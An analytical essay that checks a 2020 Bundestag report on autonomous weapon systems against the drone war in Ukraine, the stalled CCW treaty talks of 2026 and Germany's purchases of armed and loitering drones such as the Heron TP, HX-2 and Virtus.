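Grünwald and Kehl expected powerful autonomous weapon systems to require a lot of money and time, so they thought some states and armed groups might convert civilian technology instead. They noted that this was already happening with remotely controlled drones, and that most of the technology and know-how for autonomy was freely available.

The FPV drone is one such conversion, descended from hobbyists' racing drones and fitted with an explosive. The report was partly right about these conversions. It correctly predicted where the technology would come from, but it treated conversion as a makeshift for those who could not get anything better. Russia and Ukraine, which both have artillery, missiles and combat aircraft, have made converted drones a main weapon. The report's claim about the cost of powerful AWS cannot be tested yet, because no publicly known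 weapon clearly meets its definition.

The report comes closer to the economics of the war in its passage on swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate themselves. With enough technical progress, according to the report, swarms could end the practice of developing ever more expensive and specialised platforms. Many cheap devices would spread an army's strength over more targets and overload the defence. Losing any one device would matter little, so fighting power would decline gradually instead of collapsing.

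Most of these advantages have appeared in Ukraine without swarms. Each FPV drone normally has its own pilot, and long-range drones can saturate air defences by flying programmed routes at the same time. On 27 November 2026 РБК-Україна reported a raid by more than a hundred Russian drones, with almost 30 hits. The report correctly forecast a shift to large numbers of cheap drones, but expected it to depend on machines coordinating themselves, when large factories and many pilots were enough.

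The report includes an early example of a cheap weapon that finds its own targets: LOCAAS, a 45-kilogram flying munition that the US Air Force began developing in 1998. It was meant to fly more than 200 kilometres, search an area for about half an hour and compare what it found with stored three-dimensional shapes. The programme ended in the mid-2000s, apparently because of doubts about whether the weapon was reliable, controllable and legal. The Hornet has a similar range and also carries software for finding targets. Such doubts evidently matter less in a war for national survival than in peacetime development.

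### Nets, decoys and interceptors

The report's short passage on countermeasures has proved sound. Besides jamming and dummies, it suggested nets against small flying AWS and heat sources to deceive sensors. Both armies in Ukraine have since hung nets over supply roads and fitted cages to vehicles. These simple measures also work against remotely piloted drones, although a good pilot can look for a gap. The report also raised the concern that civilians would lack the protection that soldiers had. In frontline towns such as Kherson, civilians now drive under nets as well.

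In a separate list of missions, the report describes small, cheap platforms that draw enemy fire to exhaust the enemy's ammunition. Russia does this with the Gerbera, a light foam drone that it sends along with the Gerans. The report also names "counter-swarms" as a possible defence against swarms, and interceptor drones are a simple version of that idea. The report presented these only as possibilities, so they count for little as forecasts, but they were still practical advice for a defence committee.

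### Sea drones and ground robots

According to the report, hardly any armed unmanned vessels were ready for use. One of the few was Israel's Silver Marlin, a boat about 11 metres long with a remotely controlled machine gun. The report attributed the shortage to the huge distances at sea, which make power supply and communication difficult. It considered underwater vehicles far more important strategically than surface ones.

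Ukraine, which had almost no navy left, reversed that order. Its explosive boats attacked Sevastopol in October 2022 and sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* in February 2024. Together with missiles, they drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports further east. At the end of 2024 Ukraine said that one of its boats had shot down a helicopter with a missile. Operators steer these boats mainly by satellite link, and cheap satellite internet removed much of the communication problem on the surface, but it can't do so under water. Ukraine did claim in December 2025 that an underwater drone had hit a submarine in Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage.

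The war in Ukraine contradicts the report's low rating of surface drones, and this mistake was easier to avoid than the one about FPV drones. In January 2017, Houthi forces in Yemen hit a Saudi frigate with a remotely controlled explosive boat. The report's historical sketch also mentions First World War motorboats that carried explosives and were controlled through a cable. Its survey of modern vessels leaves out explosive boats because it considers only boats that carry weapons and return.

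The report's account of ground vehicles has held up better. It was accurate for 2020 and for most of the war. Grünwald and Kehl wrote that rough terrain made autonomy much harder on land, and that the robots in service were usually unarmed and used for support. Russia was the most ambitious exception. It aimed to provide 30 per cent of its combat power with remotely controlled and robotic platforms by about 2025, but its Uran-9 robot tank had reportedly disappointed in Syria. In Ukraine, ground robots have mainly carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and laid mines. Armed ones exist, and took part in the attack near Lyptsi in 2024, but they have not changed the fighting as much as aerial drones have.

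### Escalation

The chapter on security also discusses whether AWS would make war more likely. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to use force, and voters may come to accept war as normal. The report considers this argument much weaker between equal opponents, because the other side can hit back, and notes that any technology that protects soldiers has the same effect.

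Russia's decision to invade can't be used to test whether autonomous weapons make governments readier to start a war. Russia sent well over 100,000 soldiers across the border and has accepted enormous losses since, so it can't have been waiting for a way to fight without casualties. The invasion doesn't refute the point about equals either, since the Russian leadership seems to have expected a quick victory over a weaker country.

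The war offers better evidence on smaller decisions. Ukraine sends hundreds of drones a day deep into Russia, where it could hardly send pilots. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland. The report had suggested that unmanned systems could encourage provocative intrusions and that the other side would hesitate less to shoot them down, and it warned that this would create a new danger of escalation. The Polish incident led to consultations within NATO but no exchange of fire with Russia. Similarly, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing a machine can apparently calm a crisis as well as inflame it, a possibility the report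 hardly considers.

The attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 resembles another of the report's scenarios, in which AWS wait undetected near an enemy's nuclear weapons and destroy them together on command, which could upset the balance between nuclear powers. Ukraine hid small drones in lorries near the bases and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear force. But bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to reach, and Russia's submarines and missile silos were not at risk, so its ability to strike back was never in doubt. The attack shows that part of the scenario is feasible with cheap equipment, but it is little evidence of how a state would react if its whole deterrent seemed vulnerable.

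The report expected rivals in an arms race to keep matching each other's advances, and described the US and China as already beginning to do so. Russia and Ukraine clearly respond to each other. For instance, Russia has put jet engines on some of its Shaheds, and Zelenskyy has called for faster production of interceptors that can catch them, as Militarnyi reported. But two armies at war would do this with any weapon. The report warned that fear of falling behind would destabilise states at peace, and the fighting in Ukraine is poor evidence for judging that.

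The most dramatic scenario is a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on two sides react to each other, perhaps to a misread signal, and the exchange grows faster than people can follow or stop it. The American analyst Paul Scharre coined the term by analogy with the sudden stock market crashes that trading software can cause. A flash war can happen only if both sides have allowed their machines to fire in response to the other's machines and the crisis is not yet a full war. Ukraine meets neither condition, because people fly most of the drones and the two states have been fighting at full scale since 2022. The absence of a flash war there is therefore not evidence against the idea. A better test would be a tense border where both sides had left their drones and air defences in automatic mode.

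## Arms control and Germany's own purchases

Grünwald and Kehl wanted governments to agree on limits for AWS before armies had them, which is known as preventive arms control. But any member of the CCW can block a decision, and the members disagreed widely. They expected the members to agree at first only on small steps, such as voluntary confidence-building measures. Meanwhile, states might develop, spread and perhaps even use AWS, which could make a later agreement harder. Grünwald and Kehl concluded that the time to reach an agreement was gradually running out and that governments should act at once.

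Grünwald and Kehl also wrote that the more military benefit key states expect, the less willing they are to accept restrictions. This weakens the argument about delay, because a government that expects a large advantage has as much reason to refuse a treaty early as late. Delay matters more with governments that are undecided, or that could have done without a weapon but come to rely on it.

### What Germany could do

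For two legislative terms the German government had said it was working for the *Ächtung* (outlawing) of lethal autonomous weapons that take the decision over life and death away from people. Grünwald and Kehl noted that the word does not necessarily mean a binding ban. In 2018 Germany told the CCW that it rejected weapons that completely exclude people from decisions to use force against people. It also named the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as an essential attribute of autonomy. Grünwald and Kehl objected that this position left room for a wide range of weapons under minimal human supervision.

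Germany chaired the CCW's expert meetings in 2015 and 2016. In 2017, it and France proposed that states declare that people must keep the final decision on lethal force, and later add a code of conduct and a committee of technical experts. Many governments welcomed this as a middle way, while campaigners found it too weak. Grünwald and Kehl thought the declaration largely restated what states already agreed on, and that the role of mediator had kept Germany from pressing its own position harder.

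The Bundestag report nevertheless advised Germany to keep negotiating in the CCW. Even talks without a result would keep the subject on the agenda and might bring positions closer over time. If progress was too slow, Germany could also form a coalition of states, NGOs and international organisations to write rules without waiting for all states to agree. The model for this was the Ottawa process, which led to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

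They qualified this advice by noting that China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, even though such mines are of fairly limited use to strong armies, and that an AWS treaty without the leading military powers would "hardly be helpful". Less ambitious rules might attract more of these powers, but a coalition that weakens its rules until the great powers join has much the same problem as the CCW.

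The report may have been too pessimistic about treaties that great powers stay out of. According to one of its footnotes, the United States followed the main requirements of the mine ban everywhere except on the Korean peninsula from 2014 until January 2020. The treaty apparently influenced a state that had not joined it, at least for a time. However, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine ban since late 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. Their departures count against the report's hope that a coalition on the Ottawa model would draw in more and more states, since they show that members may leave when they feel threatened.

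The most far-reaching option was for Germany to unilaterally renounce the use, purchase and development of AWS, in a binding and verifiable way. It could justify this by citing the special place of human dignity among the basic rights in its constitution. To be credible, it would have to apply the same principle to research funding and arms exports. Grünwald and Kehl saw a risk that the great powers would not follow. They did not recommend one option over the others, since Germany could combine them.

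The 2020 report also pointed out that the CCW deals with the law of war, but that no forum dealt with arms races or the danger of AWS destabilising a crisis. It suggested a loose framework convention that states could tighten later, as they had done with the agreements to protect the ozone layer. The summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023 come closest to this, but their declarations are not binding.

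### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

Since 2023 Austria has brought resolutions on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block them.

| Vote in the General Assembly | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Germany voted for all three resolutions, and Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions are not binding, but they led to a report by the Secretary-General and to consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW.

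The CCW's expert group meanwhile worked on a draft called the "rolling text". Versions from 2024 and 2025 describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in these tasks. They would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. The draft thus follows the critical-functions test and covers far more than Germany's 2018 description, which referred to machines that learn and are self-aware. A drone that attacks the first lorry matching a stored picture would probably fall under the draft.

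In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss what Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, said could become the basis of a future instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots announced that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In November 2018 it had counted 28 supporters of a ban. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument could regulate most AWS without banning them, but support for new law has clearly grown.

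The attempt to agree on treaty negotiations failed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November because of Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they have until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

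The forecast that consensus would allow only small steps in the talks has proved correct. It was a safe forecast because the CCW's rules had not changed and the convention had produced little new law for many years. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. This is roughly right if we exclude a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

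The claim that delay would create obstacles is much harder to judge. Russia blocked the stronger mandate after years of using drones in Ukraine, but it had taken a similar position in 2018. It told the expert group then that existing highly automated weapons should not count as AWS, and it saw little promise in universal standards for selecting and attacking targets. The war therefore can't have caused Russia's opposition, though it may have hardened it. The United States also called negotiations premature in 2018, and its vote changed in 2025 under a new president, so domestic politics may explain the change better than events on the battlefield. The report gave no date by which the chance to regulate would be lost, and in 2026 campaigners were still urging states to act before AI weapons became too common to regulate.

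Germany's position has become clearer. In 2022 it joined France and five other European states in proposing a "two-tier" approach. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The first tier still covers very few weapons, so the proposal's effect depends almost entirely on how strict the second tier's regulation would be. Germany was not among the seven states that called for a treaty within a year. It has largely followed the most cautious part of the advice, but has left others to lead a coalition and has not renounced AWS on its own.

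### Checking software and controlling exports

Even a treaty that every major power had signed would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count tanks or missiles, but a weapon's autonomy depends mainly on its software. Grünwald and Kehl could hardly imagine states showing their weapons' control software to outsiders. A state that did could install a different version as soon as the inspectors had left. This also weakens the option of a unilateral German renunciation, which was supposed to be verifiable.

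Grünwald and Kehl described a partial solution proposed by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. Each weapon would carry a black box that kept an encrypted, tamper-proof record of its operations. If an attack seemed unlawful, investigators could examine the record without learning military secrets. Grünwald and Kehl considered this useful but insufficient, because arms control also needs assurance about what states are developing and buying before any attack.

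Records are also hard to recover from the small drones used in Ukraine. A one-way drone usually destroys its recorder when it explodes, and if the warhead fails, the enemy may get the recorder. The drone could transmit its data during flight, but jamming may cut the link just when the software takes over. A control station could still record which target the pilot had marked before the link failed. That would help to show whether a person had chosen the target, but not what the drone did afterwards.

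Export controls are also difficult because civilian companies develop much of the relevant technology. Grünwald and Kehl considered international monitoring of exports, perhaps through the UN arms register, and rules that would restrict military uses without harming civilian ones. For improvised weapons, they listed proposals such as sales restrictions on small drones, registration and a compulsory licence for pilots. These measures might hinder criminals, but not a government that builds millions of drones.

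The existing regimes suit larger weapons better. The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest rules only to systems that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, far beyond the capacity of an FPV drone. Despite sanctions, Russia's V2U drone contained a commercially available computer module from the American firm Nvidia, according to Ukrainian intelligence, so the report's doubts about controlling such goods were justified.

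The Bundestag report mentioned a draft rule that excluded lethal autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund if they lacked meaningful human control over strikes against people. The exclusion became EU law in 2021, but it leaves member states free to develop such weapons with their own money.

### Arming the Heron TP

When the TAB study appeared, Germany had no armed combat drones. In June 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee had approved the lease of five Israeli MALE drones, the Heron TP, for about 900 million euros. The aircraft can carry weapons, but the contract included none, because the governing parties had postponed the decision on arming them until parliament had debated it. In December 2020, two months after the study came out, the Social Democrats refused to approve arming the drones. Their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans argued that the line between protecting soldiers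 and killing by joystick was extremely thin.

The next coalition, led by the Social Democrats, promised in 2021 to allow armed drones under binding and transparent conditions. In April 2022, six weeks after the Russian invasion, the budget committee approved 140 missiles for the Heron TP for about 150 million euros. The invasion probably made the vote easier, but it did not cause the change of policy, which the coalition had agreed on before the invasion.

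On 4 November 2026 the committee again cleared weapons for the Heron TP, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026). Both that article and hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026) put the total for the six projects it cleared at almost 1.5 billion euros. The total includes 16 field hospitals, so it does not show how much Germany is spending on the drone's weapons.

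Military planners wanted an armed Heron TP mainly to protect soldiers on missions such as those in Afghanistan and Mali, where the enemy had little air defence. The Bundeswehr has since left both countries. Large drones have proved vulnerable in Ukraine, so the Heron TP would be a poor choice for attacking Russian troops at the front. It can still be useful for surveillance from a safe distance.

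### Loitering munitions

The Bundeswehr's newer strike drones are closer to those used in Ukraine. In February 2026 the budget committee approved buying the HX-2 from Helsing, based in Munich, and the Virtus from Stark, based in Berlin. According to press reports, the first orders were worth roughly 270 million euros for each company. The defence ministry had sought framework contracts worth a total of more than 4 billion euros, but the committee limited them to 1 billion euros per company. The first drones are meant for Germany's new brigade in Lithuania.

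The first orders are small by Ukrainian standards. If each drone cost about $35,000, the figure CSIS has used for a Shahed, 540 million euros would buy fewer than 20,000, while Ukraine makes or launches about 110,000 long-range drones a year. But Germany is not at war, and drones become outdated quickly, so a large stock could soon lose much of its value. The cap also lets parliament see how the drones perform before it commits more money.

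The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the Virtus had missed its target in all four attempts during exercises with British and German forces. Both drones did better in 2026. According to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026), the Virtus completed its live-fire tests at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November. A photograph in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) shows a Virtus flying low towards a Leopard 1, an old German tank. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the procurement office planned the first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year.

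A successful test against a tank on a range is weak evidence of how a drone will perform under jamming and enemy fire. The Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25 per cent effective hits in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). At that rate it would need four drones per hit on average. If the drones succeed or fail independently, it would need eight for about a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). In practice one jammer could defeat several at once, so eight might not be enough.

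The figure is lower than the 70 to 80 per cent that CSIS reported for guided drones in Ukraine, but it is a minimum. It may allow for drones that the enemy shoots down on the way, and "effective" may mean that a drone has to disable its target, not just hit it. A cautious estimate is more useful than a manufacturer's best result for planning how many drones to buy.

### An older loitering munition

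Germany's interest in such weapons is older than these contracts. Grünwald and Kehl listed Germany among the buyers of the Harop, which, unlike the Harpy, can also be steered remotely. They wrote that the Bundeswehr combined it with the reconnaissance drone KZO in a system called WABEP. The government said in 2009 that it regarded WABEP as a munition rather than a combat drone, and that the "shooter" could observe the target until shortly before impact, correct the course and, if necessary, break off the attack.

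It is unclear how far the Bundeswehr got with the Harop. The study relied on the government's 2009 answer, TAB's own 2011 study and a 2017 expert opinion, so it may have presented a planned purchase as equipment in service. In 2026, hartpunkt described loitering munitions as a comparatively new category for the Bundeswehr, which would be unlikely if soldiers had been using the Harop for more than a decade.

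The classification matters in any case because it could affect which weapons a treaty covers. A weapon can choose its own target whether or not it destroys itself in the attack, but in 2018 Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon excluded munitions. A treaty with that exclusion would not cover the Harop, the HX-2 or most of the drones in Ukraine, however independently they worked.

### Reversal or continuity

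Germany has reversed its policy on armed drones. In 2018 it leased aircraft without weapons, and in 2026 it is buying weapons for them as well as one-way attack drones. This does not mean its policy on AWS has changed, because a government can buy armed drones and still insist that a person decides on each attack.

The Bundeswehr already does something similar with its MANTIS air defence guns. According to Grünwald and Kehl, the guns could technically fire without a human operator, but Bundeswehr rules required one to control the firing. Supporters of the new drones can therefore argue that human control depends on training, orders and rules for each mission. They can add that Germany needs effective weapons to deter Russia and that it continues to support international rules.

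Critics can reply that Germany has set itself a very low standard. Its declared position rejects only weapons that exclude people completely, so it allows almost any purchase. Many NGOs and some governments favour a stricter test, "meaningful human control". It requires a person to have adequate information about the attack and its context, to start it by an active decision and to be accountable for the consequences.

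A pilot who marks a tank and watches the HX-2 fly into it could meet this standard. But when Helsing presented the drone in December 2024, it said that the HX-2 could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a signal or a continuous data link, and that a person would remain "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. The HX-2 is attractive partly because it can continue without a connection, but once the link has failed, a person on the loop can no longer override it. When the government justified the Harop in 2009, it relied on the ability to watch the target and break off the attack.

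Buying the HX-2 does not prove that Germany intends to let it choose targets. The army could require pilots to select every target before the link fails and forbid the drone to search for new ones. Germany's declared position might still allow the army to let the drone attack anything in a given area that matched a category of target, because a person would have chosen the area and launched the drone. That would be much harder to reconcile with meaningful human control, unless the area was small and the commander knew that no civilians were there. The rules for using the drones therefore matter more than the purchase. Grünwald and Kehl suggested that Germany set out its thinking on autonomous weapons in a national guideline, which would be a suitable place for such rules.

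Much of the public argument in February 2026 was instead about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. It is unclear whether supporters or critics of the contracts drew on the TAB study. TAB's list of press coverage ends well before the Bundestag approved the contracts.
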